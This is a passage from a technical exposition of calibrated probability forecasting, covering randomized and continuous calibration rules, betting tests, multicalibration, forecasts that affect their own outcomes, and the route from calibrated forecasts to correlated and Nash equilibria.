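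Today's forecast will have a new error, y − p, positive if it rains and negative if it doesn't. The forecaster wants it to have the opposite sign to the past error in the same bin, as in the K29 rule, so that the two partly cancel. Their product should therefore be negative, or at least small.

| Forecast | Probability | Past error | Product if it rains | Product if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
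| 0.4 | 3/4 | +0.1 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | −0.3 | −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15 | −0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.15 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |

The expected product is 0.0075 whether or not it rains. If she had not randomized, Nature could have raised the product to 0.06 by making it rain when she said 0.4, or to 0.15 by keeping the day dry when she said 0.5.

The weather doesn't affect the expected product. Rain raises the new error by exactly 1 whichever forecast she draws, so it changes the expected product by 1 times the average past error, which is zero. The remaining 0.0075 arises because the two forecasts are 0.1 apart. It equals 3/4 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is the probability of forecasting 0.4, times the past error for that forecast, times the distance between the two forecasts. A finer grid would make it smaller.

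The table is a small game in which the minimax theorem can be checked by hand. If Nature made it rain with probability 0.475, the expected product would be 0.0075 for both forecasts, so the forecaster could do no better with these two forecasts even if she knew this probability. Her three-to-one mixture achieves the same expected product without knowing anything about the weather.

Sometimes she can do better. If 0.4 had an error of −0.1 and 0.5 an error of +0.3, the same mixture would make the expected product −0.0075 whatever the weather. Foster and Hart note that such a pair is preferable, but it does not always exist.

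The forecaster must draw one of the two forecasts rather than announce their weighted average, 0.425. Mannor and Stoltz (2010) explain why in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, for their own, similar method. A draw places the day in the bin for 0.4 or the bin for 0.5, where the new error can offset old ones. A forecast of 0.425 would go into a different bin, and rounding it would always put it in the bin for 0.4. Either way, the rule would be deterministic again, and Nature could defeat it.

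### The guarantee of 1/(2N)

Foster and Hart prove that the expected average calibration error of this rule ends up no higher than 1/(2N), whatever the weather. For N = 10, this bound is 0.05.

To see why, take the squared past error of each forecast, multiply it by the number of days on which she used that forecast, and call the sum of the results X. Then X/T is the average squared error, and the average calibration error is at most its square root.

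Suppose she has already used today's forecast on n days, with past error e, and its new error is v. Then X changes by

2ev − e² + (v − e)²/(n + 1).

The expected value of the product ev is half the grid spacing, 1/(2N), times the average size of the past error. In the example the average size is 3/4 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.15, and a twentieth of this is 0.0075. The first two terms together are therefore expected to add no more than the average value of

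|e|/N − e².

This expression is at most 1/(4N²), which it reaches when |e| = 1/(2N). It is negative when past errors are larger than 1/N. In the example, the first two terms have an expected value of 0.015 − 0.03 = −0.015, so they reduce X on average.

The third term is at most 1/(n + 1), because v − e is the difference between today's outcome and the past frequency of rain, which can't exceed 1 in either direction. Over all the days on which she uses a particular forecast, these terms add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only like a logarithm. There are N + 1 forecasts on the grid, so after T days

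expected X/T ≤ 1/(4N²) + (N + 1) × (1 + ln T)/T.

The last term tends to zero as T grows, so taking the square root leaves 1/(2N). With N = 10, the expected average calibration error is at most 0.062 after 100,000 days, and the bound then falls towards 0.05. Foster and Hart also show how to replace this guarantee about the expected error with one that holds with probability one.

No rule can do better in the long run on this grid. Suppose it rains each day with probability 1/(2N), independently of everything else. For N = 10 this is 5%, halfway between the permitted forecasts 0 and 0.1, so every permitted forecast is off by at least 0.05. The forecaster can lower this limit by using a finer grid, but she then needs a longer record to get close to it.

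The forecaster can bring the error down to zero by switching to finer grids as the game goes on. Mannor and Stoltz divide the days into stages, each twice as long as the one before, and reduce the tolerance at each stage. For a choice between rain and no rain, the ninth stage could last 512 days with a tolerance of 1/8, and the twelfth 4,096 days with a tolerance of 1/16. The average calibration error then tends to zero with probability one, whatever strategy Nature uses.

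Their method also works for more than two kinds of weather. They treat the average errors in all the bins as the coordinates of a single point, which the forecaster tries to steer close to zero. David Blackwell proved in a 1956 paper that a player can steer such an average into a convex target region if, for every randomized choice her opponent might make, she has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the region. Here the reply is the grid forecast closest to the true probabilities. Hart's proof uses the same reasoning, but this method applies it one day at a time, so the forecaster can compute her draw by solving a manageable optimization problem each day. The computation grows exponentially with the number of kinds of weather, because the grid must have many more points.

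### Betting tests and the random number generator

Sceptic can detect failures that no frequency check reveals, so a forecaster might want protection from his bets too. Vovk and Shafer proved in 2005 that she can get this protection by randomizing. As in defensive forecasting, Sceptic announces S(p), the number of tickets he will buy at price p, before she forecasts. But S may now be discontinuous, as long as it is bounded and Sceptic can't go into debt.

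The bettor's doubling strategy against Dawid's sequence, which switches from betting on rain to betting against it at a forecast of 0.5, shows how randomization helps. Suppose he has a capital of 1 and the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. If it rains, he gains 1 when she says 0.49 and loses about 0.96 when she says 0.51. If it stays dry, he loses about 0.96 when she says 0.49 and gains 1 when she says 0.51. His expected gain is about 0.02 in either case, whereas a deterministic forecaster can lose 1 to him every day. If she chooses between 0.499 and 0.501 instead, his expected gain is only 0.002.

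Even this small average gain depends on luck, because each day her coin determines whether Sceptic doubles his money or loses nearly all of it. To turn 1 into 1,024 in ten days, as he did against Laplace's rule, he would need ten lucky tosses in a row.

For any other bounded S, Vovk and Shafer start with a single day. If the forecaster knew that the chance of rain was q, she would forecast q, and Sceptic's expected gain would be S(q) × (q − q) = 0. Rounding q to a fine enough grid adds very little to his expected gain, because the number of tickets is bounded. By the minimax theorem, she therefore has a probability distribution over the grid that keeps his expected gain below any small positive limit she chooses, whether or not it rains. If she picks a small number ε and sets the limit at ε/2 on the first day, ε/4 on the second, ε/8 on the third, and so on, his expected gain over the whole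 game is at most ε.

But Sceptic may still get rich by luck. Vovk and Shafer keep track of his luck by making the random number generator a player in the game. A day then goes as follows.

1. Sceptic announces S.
2. The forecaster announces the probabilities with which the generator should pick each forecast.
3. Nature chooses the weather.
4. The forecaster bets on which forecast the generator will pick, at odds no better than the probabilities she has just announced.
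5. The generator picks the forecast, and both Sceptic and the forecaster settle their bets.

The forecaster starts with a capital of 1 and, like Sceptic, must never go into debt. In the fourth step, she copies his bets. She already knows the weather, so she knows how much each possible forecast would earn him. She bets to win that amount minus the day's allowance, all divided by 1 + ε. For instance, if it rains when Sceptic is using the doubling strategy, she bets that the generator will pick 0.49. The rules permit her bet because Sceptic's expected gain is no greater than the allowance, so her own expected gain is zero or less.

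Adding up the days gives, at every point in the game,

Sceptic's capital ≤ (1 + ε) × the forecaster's capital.

Sceptic can therefore become rich only if the forecaster becomes about equally rich by betting against the generator. If the generator really follows the forecaster's probabilities, then by Ville's inequality the probability that the forecaster's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ε = 0.01, the probability that Sceptic's capital ever exceeds 20.2 is therefore also at most 1 in 20. Vovk and Shafer conclude that all of Sceptic's gains can be attributed to the generator.

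This covers any test that Sceptic can turn into bets, including the law of the iterated logarithm. The bound also holds after any number of days, whereas much of the earlier work on randomized calibration concerned only the infinite long run.

Oddly, the generator picks the forecast only after the weather is known. Vovk and Shafer show that the forecast can come first if the forecaster says beforehand what she would bet on the draw in each kind of weather. The inequality still holds, but a Nature that sees the forecast could then choose the weather that makes the forecaster's bets pay. Both the forecaster and Sceptic might get rich even though the generator was working perfectly, so the inequality is reassuring only if Nature ignores the draw.

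### Many selection rules at once

Checking a few subsequences may not be enough to reveal a simple pattern. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, two dry days and then two wet days repeat forever, while the forecaster says 0.5 every day. It rains on half of all days, half of the odd days and half of the even days. But it rains on every day that follows two dry days, so a selection rule that picks those days reveals the pattern.

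If the judge has a short list of selection rules that don't depend on the current forecast, the forecaster can be calibrated on the days each rule selects by running several copies of a calibrated forecasting rule. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes this method. For example, the rules "check the odd days" and "check the days after rain" divide the days into four groups, according to which of the rules select each day. The forecaster uses a separate copy for each group, and each copy is calibrated on its own days. The odd days consist of two complete groups, as do the days after rain, so she is also calibrated on both of these sets of days.

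Ten selection rules could require 1,024 copies, so this soon becomes impractical. It also fails for selection rules that depend on the forecast, because she would have to know her forecast before choosing the copy that produces it. Other methods avoid both problems. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, the bound on their error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rules. Going from a thousand rules to a million raises this bound by about 40%.

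The list can also be infinite. Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, allow any countable list of subsequences, such as the odd days or the days after rain, and divide each one by the interval containing the forecast. Their randomized method makes the average forecast match the frequency of rain in every subdivision in the long run, for every infinite sequence of weather. Ehud Lehrer had already proved this in 2001 for selection rules that depend only on past outcomes.

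Vovk and Shafer use their betting game to obtain a slightly more general result, in which a selection rule may use all past forecasts and outcomes as well as today's forecast. Sceptic divides his money among accounts that each test one selection rule, and the forecaster defends against the combined strategy. With probability one she keeps his capital bounded, so her forecasts are calibrated under every rule he tests.

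The list can even include every selection rule that a computer program can apply. The forecaster would then learn the pattern of two dry and two wet days, because one of the rules picks the days after two dry ones. It always rains on those days, so her average forecast on them must tend to 1. She would also learn any other weather pattern that a program can generate. One rule could pick the days on which the program predicts rain, and another the days on which it predicts none. Her average forecast would tend to 1 on the rainy days and to 0 on the dry ones.

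This is close to what Putnam demanded of an inductive method, and his diagonal argument still applies. No program could run such a forecasting rule, even with access to a perfect random number generator. If one could, another program could calculate the forecaster's average forecast for each day over all her possible random draws, and generate rain whenever that average was below 0.5. If infinitely many days were wet, her forecasts on those days would average at most 0.5 in expectation, when they should tend to 1. If only finitely many were wet, her forecasts on the dry days would average at least 0.5 in expectation, when they should tend to 0.

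## How little randomness is enough, and how the two workarounds connect

The neighbouring-forecasts rule draws each forecast from two adjacent values on a grid, so anyone who knows the rule can predict the forecast almost exactly. Such a small amount of randomness suggests that the randomized and continuous methods are related. Vovk confirmed this in 2007 by deriving the randomized method from the continuous one. In his derivation, the forecaster smooths Sceptic's bets herself and finds a deterministic forecast that is safe against the smoothed bets. That forecast determines which nearby values she draws from, and with what probabilities.

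### Smoothing a bet that jumps

Suppose Sceptic has a capital of 1 and uses his doubling strategy, which switches from buying to selling at 0.5. The forecaster uses the grid 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. These are Sceptic's gains at the two grid values on either side of the switch.

| Forecast | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | −2/3 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Whichever single probability the forecaster announces, the bettor doubles his money in one kind of weather. Vovk's construction gets around this for yes-or-no events.

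1. Give every forecast p a weight on each of the two nearest grid values, with more weight on the closer one. A forecast of 0.44 gets a weight of 0.6 on 0.4 and 0.4 on 0.5. These are the weights of the triangular fuzzy bins.
2. Imagine an averaged Sceptic, who places the corresponding mixture of bets. At 0.44 he gains 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. His gains change continuously with p, even though the real Sceptic's bets jump.
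3. Charge the averaged Sceptic a small fee. He has a slight advantage, because at 0.44 he still buys some tickets at 0.4 and sells others at 0.5. If the chance of rain really were 0.44, he would gain 0.088 on average. In this example, a fee of 0.092 is enough to cancel his advantage at every forecast.
4. Apply the theorem about continuous bets. It gives a forecast at which the averaged Sceptic can't gain more than the fee, whatever the weather. Here a suitable forecast is about 0.4455, with weights of 6/11 on 0.4 and 5/11 on 0.5. He gains 1/11, or about 0.091, whether or not it rains.
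5. Draw the actual forecast using these weights as probabilities. The forecaster says 0.4 with probability 6/11 and 0.5 with probability 5/11.

The real Sceptic's expected gain against this draw equals the averaged Sceptic's certain gain against 0.4455, so it is also 1/11. By randomizing, the forecaster in effect supplies the continuity that the test lacks. On a grid of hundredths, she would draw 0.49 or 0.50, and the Sceptic's expected gain would be 1/101.

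Each forecast has weight on only two grid values, so the forecaster needs to draw from at most two, and they can be as close together as she likes. With three kinds of weather, she needs at most three values. The minimax argument gives less control. In Foster and Hart's version, a forecast of rain or no rain may require a draw from as many as four values, which could lie anywhere on the grid.

With many kinds of weather, however, smoothing requires computing a fixed point, which is believed to be hard, whereas the minimax method only requires solving a linear program.

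### Rounding a public forecast at random

Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, have a forecaster follow a deterministic, weakly calibrated rule and publish its forecasts to many digits. An observer who wants forecasts calibrated in sharp bins then rounds them at random. If the published forecast is 0.8606, an observer rounding to two digits uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 with probability 0.94, which keeps the average at 0.8606. Kakade and Foster call this "almost deterministic" because the rounded forecasts stay calibrated even if Nature knows the published forecast, as long as it can't predict how the observer will round.

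The method works because the probability of rounding a forecast to a grid value equals the forecast's weight in the triangular bin centred on that value. Cancelling errors in the fuzzy bins therefore cancels most of the expected errors in the sharp ones. Suppose the forecaster uses the K29 rule with eleven triangular bins for 10,000 days, and an observer rounds her forecasts to tenths. The observer's calibration error has three sources.

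- The published forecasts have a total error of at most 332 in the fuzzy bins.
- Rounding moves a forecast by at most 0.05 on average, which adds at most 500.
- Luck in the draws adds at most about 235 in expectation.

The expected total is at most 1,067, or 0.107 per day. The first and third parts grow only as the square root of the number of days, so the bound falls to 0.056 per day after a million days and approaches 0.05, which is also the limit of the neighbouring-forecasts rule on this grid.

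The remaining error of 0.05 can actually occur. Suppose it rains exactly when the published forecast is below 0.45. The published forecasts then settle around 0.45, and a judge who separates them exactly at 0.45 finds that it always rained after those below 0.45 and never after the others. The observer rounds about half of these forecasts to 0.4 and half to 0.5, independently of the weather. It rains on about 45% of the days in each group, so both rounded forecasts are off by 0.05, half a grid step.

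### Why a fixed grid is not enough

To protect herself over the whole game, the forecaster has to keep the sum of Sceptic's expected gains small. She can't do this with a fixed grid. On a grid of tenths, for example, Sceptic can use the doubling strategy to gain an expected 1/11 of his capital every day. Vovk therefore sets a daily limit on Sceptic's expected gain and halves it each day. If the limits add up to 0.01, the limit for day 10 is about 0.00001. Even if Sceptic still has a capital of only 1, she must then choose between forecasts as close as 0.49999 and 0.5. By day 100 she would need about 32 decimal places.

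Halving is faster than necessary, since any series of allowances with the same total works. She could allow 0.01/(n(n + 1)) on day n, which also adds up to 0.01. If Sceptic's capital stayed near 1, about ten decimal places would then be enough after 10,000 days.

But she must still refine the grid, as V'yugin proved in 2008. Suppose the forecasts she might draw on any one day are always at least Δ apart, although they may differ from day to day. Nature knows the probability of each forecast but not which one she draws. It keeps the day dry if she is more likely than not to forecast 0.5 or more, and otherwise makes it rain. Then, in the long run, the total error in the low bin or the high bin, divided by the number of days T, keeps coming arbitrarily close to 0.25Δ or exceeding it.

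To prove this, let a be the highest forecast below 0.5 that she might draw, and b the lowest forecast of 0.5 or more that she might draw. We add up y − p separately in each bin and subtract the high bin's total from the low bin's.

- On a wet day, she draws a low forecast with probability at least 1/2, which raises the difference by at least 1 − a. A high forecast lowers it by at most 1 − b. The expected change is therefore at least (1 − a)/2 − (1 − b)/2 = (b − a)/2.
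- On a dry day, she draws a high forecast with probability above 1/2, which raises the difference by at least b. A low forecast lowers it by at most a. The expected change is again at least (b − a)/2.

Since b − a is at least Δ, the difference between the two totals grows by at least Δ/2 per day on average. Random variation in the draws averages out by the law of large numbers, so after T days the totals differ by roughly TΔ/2 or more. At least one of them is then about TΔ/4 or more away from zero.

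For example, if she tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.5, Nature makes it rain. The expected error is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 in the low bin and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the high bin, so the difference grows by 0.05. If she instead chooses 0.5 with probability slightly above one half, Nature keeps the day dry and the difference still grows by at least 0.05.

On a grid with spacing 1/N, the absolute errors in the two bins add up to at least 1/(2N) per day in the long run. Finer bins can only raise the calibration error, so no randomized rule on this grid can guarantee an error below 1/(2N). The neighbouring-forecasts rule guarantees an error of at most 1/(2N), the lowest possible guarantee on this grid.

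Foster and Hart gave a simpler example for the same limit, in which it rains with a fixed probability halfway between the grid values 0 and 1/N. But a judge who uses only the low and high bins might find no error in that example, because forecasts of 0, which are too low, can cancel forecasts of 1/N, which are too high. V'yugin's Nature produces the full error in just two bins, although its strategy requires the forecaster's probabilities every day.

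In practice, this is a small problem for a forecaster who publishes whole percentages. The two bins' errors need only add up to 0.005 per day, or 50 over 10,000 days, which is about the size of the random error in forecasting a fair coin. But a bettor can still make large gains from small errors if they persist. Suppose Sceptic opens one account that buys when the forecast is low and another that sells when it is high, each trading 0.025 tickets per unit of capital. On a grid of tenths, with average luck in the draws, at least one account will have multiplied its money by more than ten trillion after 100,000 days. On whole percentages, with suitably smaller bets, this would take about a hundred times as long. A fixed grid can therefore be good enough for frequency tests, but the guarantee against every betting strategy requires ever finer forecasts.

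### Announcing both neighbours

The forecaster in Gupta and Ramdas's game needs no random draw because they may announce two neighbouring values instead of one. A second choice also helps in computing, where the effect is called "the power of two choices". If each of n jobs goes to one of n servers at random, the number of jobs on the busiest server typically grows roughly like log n. Sending each job to the less busy of two randomly chosen servers reduces this to about log log n.

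A forecaster divides the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal ranges and may use only their midpoints as forecasts. With m = 10, these are 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Each day she announces either one midpoint or two neighbouring ones. If she announces two, the day counts under the higher one if it rains and under the lower one if it doesn't. The two must be neighbours, because otherwise she could announce 0 and 1 every day and never be wrong.

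She calls a forecast sound if the frequency of rain on the days counted under it lies within its range, or if no days have been counted under it yet. She then applies two rules.

1. If some forecast is sound, she announces it alone.
2. Otherwise, she finds two neighbours such that it has rained too often for the lower one's range and too seldom for the higher one's. She announces both.

Such a pair always exists when no forecast is sound, for the same reason as in the neighbouring-forecasts rule.

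Suppose it has rained on 21 of the 40 days counted under 0.45 and on 19 of the 40 counted under 0.55. The frequency for 0.45 is 52.5%, above its range of 40% to 50%, and the frequency for 0.55 is 47.5%, below its range of 50% to 60%. The forecaster announces both forecasts. If it rains, the record for 0.55 improves to 20 rainy days out of 41, or 48.8%. If it stays dry, the record for 0.45 improves to 21 rainy days out of 41, or 51.2%.

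To prove that the rule works, count how many wet days each forecast has above or below the number its range allows. When a forecast is sound, one more day can put it at most one wet day outside the allowed number. When it isn't, the next day counted under it moves the record in the right direction, and even if this carries the record past the other end of the range, it overshoots by less than one wet day. No forecast is ever more than one wet day outside its range, so

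average calibration error ≤ 1/(2m) + m/T.

The first term is the tolerance, half the width of a range. With m = 10, the bound is 0.06 after 1,000 days and 0.0501 after 100,000. It holds for every sequence and doesn't depend on luck. The bound for the neighbouring-forecasts rule with the same spacing is still 0.062 after 100,000 days. Gupta and Ramdas also prove that if the forecaster draws a single forecast each day, Nature can keep the expected error in excess of the tolerance from shrinking faster than 1/√T. They suspected that m/T has the best possible dependence on T, but did not prove it. They also left open whether more than two choices would help and how to handle more than two kinds of weather.

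Sceptic's doubling strategy, which buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.5, shows the connection with Vovk's construction most clearly. If the forecaster draws randomly between the two, Sceptic keeps a small expected gain. If the forecaster announces both and Sceptic must settle his bet at the one that counts, he loses either way, because 0.5, where he sold, counts if it rains, and 0.4, where he bought, counts if it stays dry. All these methods look for the point where the test switches from indicating that the forecasts are too low to indicating that they are too high. A continuous test is neutral at that point, a randomizing forecaster draws between forecasts on either side of it, and Gupta and Ramdas's forecaster announces both.

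Gupta and Ramdas argue that a narrow interval is nearly as useful to the public as a single number, and they compare it to a bookmaker's slightly different prices for buying and selling. Their guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests, though, because it doesn't cover the intervals as the public hears them. The judge assigns each interval to one of its ends only after seeing the weather, and Nature can exploit this.

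Let m = 10. On the first ten days the forecaster tries each forecast once, and it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. No forecast is now sound, so on day 11 she announces 0.45 and 0.55 together. It rains, which brings the record for 0.55 to one wet day out of two, just inside its range, so on day 12 she announces 0.55 alone. It stays dry, which makes 0.55 unsound again. On day 13 she announces both, it rains, and the pattern repeats forever.

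Under the official count, it rains on nearly half of the days assigned to 0.55, which is within the tolerance. But it always rains when the public announcement is "45% to 55%" and never rains when it is "55%". A gambler who hears the announcement before betting can win every day from day 11 on. If a judge files each interval under its midpoint, the forecaster is again using a deterministic rule that announces one number a day, so by Dawid's argument some such sequence is unavoidable.

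## When the outcome depends on the forecast

Rain does not depend on the forecast, but many other events do. If drivers hear on the radio that a bridge will probably be jammed, some take another route and the jam may never form. Continuity can help the forecaster in two separate ways. If the judge's test is continuous, the forecaster can still pass it on every sequence of outcomes. If the drivers' response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast changes the chance of a jam only slightly, then there is at least one probability she can publish that will match the resulting chance of a jam.

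### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Suppose that when the radio announces a probability p, the chance of a jam is

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6 × p.

Announcing 0% leaves the chance at 90%, and announcing 90% lowers it to 36%, so both forecasts are wrong. A correct forecast satisfies f(p) = p, which gives p = 0.9/1.6, or 56.25%. At that figure, just enough drivers stay away to make the forecast correct. A forecaster who announces it every day will be calibrated in the long run, even with sharp bins.

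Every continuous response f has a fixed point, a forecast p for which f(p) = p. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. Oakes's function had to jump to avoid having a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem gives the same result for a forecast made up of several numbers.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls that year, used Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct public forecast can exist despite the reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani's example is a market in which the price depends on what suppliers expect, and their expectations depend on the published price forecast. In Simon's case, vote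 shares change one voter at a time, so the forecast may differ from the result by a vote, or by more if many voters switch at the same published figure.

The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the forecaster had to reach the correct forecast by repeated correction. This works in the bridge example. If she starts with 90% and always replaces her forecast with the chance it would produce, she gets 36%, 68.4%, 49.0% and so on, approaching 56.25%. But Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that Buck had misunderstood their theorem, which doesn't require the corrections to converge. If f(p) = 1 − p, for instance, a forecaster who starts with 90% will alternate between 90% and 10% forever, even though 50% is correct.

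A more serious problem is how much the forecaster has to know. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know the whole response function, including how much people believe her. If only half the drivers in the example pay attention, f(p) becomes 0.9 − 0.3 × p and the correct forecast rises to about 69%. If she still forecast 56.25%, a jam would follow 73% of the time. In more realistic models, a correct forecast may also not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the public forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

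When a fixed point exists, a forecaster can find it without knowing f. Foster and Hart show that if the response is continuous and stays the same, a smoothly calibrated deterministic rule must make most of its forecasts close to fixed points. The K29 rule with eleven triangular bins shows why. In the bridge example, every forecast between 0.3 and 0.5 is too low by at least 0.1, so each full day's weight in the bin centred at 0.4 adds at least 0.1 to that bin's expected error. But the rule keeps the error in each bin below √T, so the expected weight in this bin is at most 10√T, which is 1% of the days when T is a million.

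There can be several fixed points, and some are better than others. A bank run, for example, becomes more likely when people expect one. Suppose its chance is 3p² − 2p³ after a published forecast of p. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% are then all correct, so the forecaster can't use calibration to choose between them. Forecasting 0 prevents the run and gets a perfect Brier score, whereas forecasting 50% scores 0.25, the worst of any forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that influence their own outcomes, reports that most responses have fixed points, but that the score at a fixed point can be arbitrarily bad.

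### When the response jumps

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylized example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The authorities order social distancing if and only if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. With distancing there are few infections, and without it there are many. A forecast of 50% or less therefore guarantees many infections, and a higher forecast guarantees few, so no forecast is correct. This is Dawid's recipe, except when the forecast is exactly 50%.

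Boeken and colleagues propose that the forecaster state one probability for each decision. Here she would say 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The authorities choose distancing, and her forecast is correct. Climate scientists make this kind of forecast when they predict temperatures under different pollution scenarios. The method works if the forecast affects infections only through the decision. If people also stay at home because they have read the forecast, there may again be no correct forecast. A judge can directly check only the forecast for the decision the authorities made, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other one.

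A forecaster who has to give a single probability can still pass continuous tests. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that she can learn to pass them efficiently by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes. She doesn't need to know how the outcome responds to the forecast, and the response can jump. He takes any method that keeps errors small on every sequence and turns its behavior over n trials into a single randomized rule, whose error shrinks roughly like 1/√n. In the Covid example, she could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half, much like the forecaster who alternates between 50.01% and 49.99% against Dawid's sequence.

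### Leaked forecasts

Drivers can react to a forecast only if they hear it before they choose a route. Foster and Hart call a forecast leaked if whoever controls the outcome knows it before acting. A deterministic rule with continuous calibration keeps its guarantee even when its forecasts leak. Whoever controls the outcome could have computed the forecast anyway, and the guarantee holds whichever outcome follows.

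The guarantee for a randomized rule, by contrast, holds on average over draws that Nature can't see. In the earlier example of a draw between 0.4 and 0.5, the expected product of the past error and the new one was 0.0075 regardless of the weather. If Nature sees the draw and chooses the worse weather each time, the expected product rises to 0.0825 and the errors build up. Nature can then keep the average calibration error at 0.5 or more by following Dawid's recipe every day.

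A leak of the random draw does less damage if the forecaster only ever draws between two very close values. She loses calibration in sharp bins, but Foster and Hart note that Foster's 1999 rule remains smoothly calibrated, since wide fuzzy bins count the two values almost equally. A traffic service can be calibrated in sharp bins if it randomizes and hides the draw until the roads have filled up, but then no driver can use the forecast. If it publishes in time for drivers to use the forecast, it can guarantee calibration only in fuzzy bins.

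### Best replies and correlated equilibrium

In a repeated game, each player can forecast what the others will do and then choose a best reply, the action with the highest expected payoff given that forecast. The players' forecasts therefore influence the actions they predict. The result depends on whether the forecasts are private and random or shared and deterministic.

Two drivers meet at a crossing every day. A driver who waits gets 0, one who goes while the other waits gets 1, and if both go, each gets −9. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses her actions with fixed probabilities, independently of the others, and nobody can gain by changing her own probabilities alone. In one such equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/10. Going then gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as waiting, so neither driver can gain by changing her own probability.

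A traffic light gives both drivers a better result. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) describes an umpire who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only her own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the umpire's advice while the others follow it. A light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other meets this condition, because each driver can tell from her own light whether the other will wait or go. Each driver gets 0.5 a day on average.

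Foster and Vohra proved that players can reach correlated equilibria without an umpire. If each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions, plays a best reply, and always breaks ties the same way, the long-run frequencies of the action pairs approach the set of correlated equilibria. To prove this, they consider all the days when the first driver goes.

1. On each of these days, she had a forecast for which going was a best reply.
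2. Going is also a best reply to the average of these forecasts, because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities.
3. By calibration, this average matches how often the other driver actually went on those days.

So if an umpire drew action pairs with the observed frequencies and advised her to go, she would have no reason to refuse. The same argument applies to her other action and to the other driver.

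The tie-breaking condition is necessary. Suppose both players in matching pennies forecast 50% heads every round. They are then indifferent between heads and tails, and suppose both break the tie by playing heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match, so the same player loses every round. She would do better by playing the opposite side each time, so the resulting pattern of play is not a correlated equilibrium.

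Each player can use her own randomized forecasting rule, and nobody else can prevent her from being calibrated. But the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Foster and Vohra show that, for almost every game, suitable calibrated rules can lead to any correlated equilibrium, so calibration alone can't guarantee a Nash equilibrium. For example, the two drivers might take turns, each correctly forecasting whose turn it is.

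### Nash equilibrium from a shared forecast

To get a Nash equilibrium, Kakade and Foster, and later Foster and Hart, change both the forecasts and the replies. All the players use the same deterministic, continuously calibrated rule to forecast everyone's actions, including their own. Each player's reply then varies continuously with this shared forecast.

An exact best reply would not work because it can change abruptly when the forecast changes slightly. In matching pennies, the player who wants the coins to match should switch from always tails to always heads as soon as the forecast for the other coin passes 50% heads. She can instead raise her probability of playing heads gradually, from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at 55%. With 1 at stake in each round, this lowers her average winnings by at most 0.025 per round if the forecast is right, because heads and tails have nearly the same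 expected payoff when the forecast is near 50%.

Let c be the shared forecast, and let β(c) be the probabilities with which each player chooses each action in reply to it. Foster and Hart's argument has three steps.

1. The forecasts are calibrated for the actions the players take. By the law of large numbers, they are also calibrated for the probabilities with which the players choose them.
2. Whenever the forecast is c, the players use the same probabilities β(c), and for forecasts near c they use nearly the same ones. Their average play at such forecasts is therefore close to β(c). Calibration requires it to be close to c as well, so c ≈ β(c) in almost all rounds.
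3. Call the actual play x, so x = β(c). Since c is close to x and β is continuous, β(c) is close to β(x), which gives x ≈ β(x). The players are thus approximately best-replying to what they are all really doing, which makes x an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the shared forecast for matching pennies is 50% heads for the player who wants a match and 60% heads for her opponent. She responds to the 60% forecast by always playing heads, so her own 50% forecast is off by 50 percentage points. A continuously calibrated rule can make forecasts like this only in a vanishing share of rounds, so in almost all rounds it must forecast close to 50% heads for both players.

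If every reply is within ε of the best possible payoff, then for any ε′ larger than ε, the share of rounds in which no player could gain more than ε′ by deviating tends to 1 with probability one. This result concerns individual rounds, whereas Foster and Vohra's concerns only frequencies over the whole game.

Both changes to the forecasts are necessary. The players react to the forecast, so it is always leaked, and only the weaker, continuous kind of calibration can be guaranteed when forecasts are leaked. The players must also all react to the same forecast, which private random draws would prevent. A randomized rule could work if the draws were public or if a statistics office issued one forecast to everybody.

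Players don't need to know each other's payoffs, but they have to agree on a forecasting rule before the game. Foster and Hart mention a general principle that some coordination must appear either in the equilibrium itself, as with the traffic light, or in the process that leads to it. They also concede that calibration is not the only way to reach equilibrium. The players could agree on a list of action probabilities to try in order, use a prearranged action to signal that they are content with the current entry, and stop at the first one that suits everybody. The theorem shows that calibrated forecasts can lead to Nash equilibrium, but not that real players would reach it this way.

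### Statements about their own probability

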